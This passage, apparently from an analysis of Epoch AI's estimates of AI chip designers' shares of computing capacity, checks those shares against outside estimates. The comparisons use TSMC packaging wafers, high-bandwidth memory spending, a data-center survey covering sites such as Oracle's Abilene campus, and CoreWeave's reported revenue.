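That common supply chain provides a way to check the shares, because analysts estimate how many wafers of TSMC's advanced packaging each designer uses. Epoch AI converts its chip counts into wafers and compares the results with estimates from the bank JP Morgan and the research firm Global Semi Research.

| Designer and year | Epoch AI (wafers) | Outside estimate (wafers) |
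|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan, all Broadcom) |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JP Morgan, all Broadcom) |

Epoch's and JP Morgan's estimates for Nvidia and AMD are within 10% of each other. JP Morgan's figures for Google are much higher than Epoch's, but they may include chips that Broadcom makes for other customers, such as Meta. If all the extra wafers were for TPUs, and Google's capacity rose in proportion, Nvidia's share of the stock in September 2025 would fall from 64.5% to about 62%.

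Epoch estimates that Nvidia used about 59% of the world's supply of this packaging in 2025 and Google about 13%. The four designers together used 87%, so Nvidia's share among them was about 67%. That is close to its 68% share of the computing capacity the four sold that year, according to the revised figures.

The match is partly a coincidence, because wafer counts measure area rather than speed. Dividing each designer's 2025 sales by its wafers gives about 35 H100e per wafer for Google, 24 for Nvidia and 13 for AMD. The wafer estimates are therefore a reasonable check on the number of chips, but not on the conversion to H100e. They also include chips that Nvidia made but hadn't sold.

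Memory gives a similar picture. The research firm TrendForce independently estimated each designer's share of spending on high-bandwidth memory in 2025:

| Designer | Epoch AI | TrendForce |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |
| AMD | 7% | 10% |

The two are close for Nvidia and Google but further apart for Amazon and AMD. Nvidia's share of memory can differ from its share of capacity because memory per H100e varies by chip. A B300 has 114 gigabytes per H100e, compared with 80 for an H100.

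Epoch AI builds its packaging and memory figures on the same chip counts as the sales shares, so those figures alone are not independent evidence. Agreement with outside analysts is the useful evidence, though these analysts may rely on some of the same company statements and news reports.

Epoch's survey of data centers uses satellite images, permits and company statements, instead of sales, to estimate how much power each site can supply to its computers. In September 2026, the survey covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December, Epoch AI's estimate of coverage had risen to 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

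The survey provides little independent evidence about designers' shares. The world total used to calculate its coverage comes from the sales database. Epoch also often does not know which chips a site contains, so it infers them from its ownership data, which are based on the sales estimates, and assumes that chips are installed one quarter after they are sold.

A site's computing capacity depends heavily on its chips as well as its power. Amazon's New Carlisle site has 1,037 megawatts of power for computers and 818,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts but 1,019,000 H100e, because its Nvidia chips do more operations per watt. A wrong guess about the chips would therefore distort the estimate of capacity even if the power figure were exact.

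The sites covered are not a representative sample either. Most are in the United States, and Epoch favors large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Calculating designers' shares from these sites would probably understate Huawei's.

The survey is more useful for checking estimates for individual owners. Epoch estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025, and that Abilene had about 250,000 installed by September. About half is a plausible share for Oracle's largest project, since the company also had other AI customers to supply.

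CoreWeave's accounts provide another check on chips in operation. Epoch AI used Nvidia's overall sales to estimate the company's mix of chips, allowed for installation delays, and assumed typical rental prices and 80% use. This gave an estimated 2025 revenue of $4.93 billion, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. The match supports Epoch's assumptions about Nvidia's chip mix and installation times, but CoreWeave had only about 4% of the world's capacity, and almost all of it came from Nvidia.
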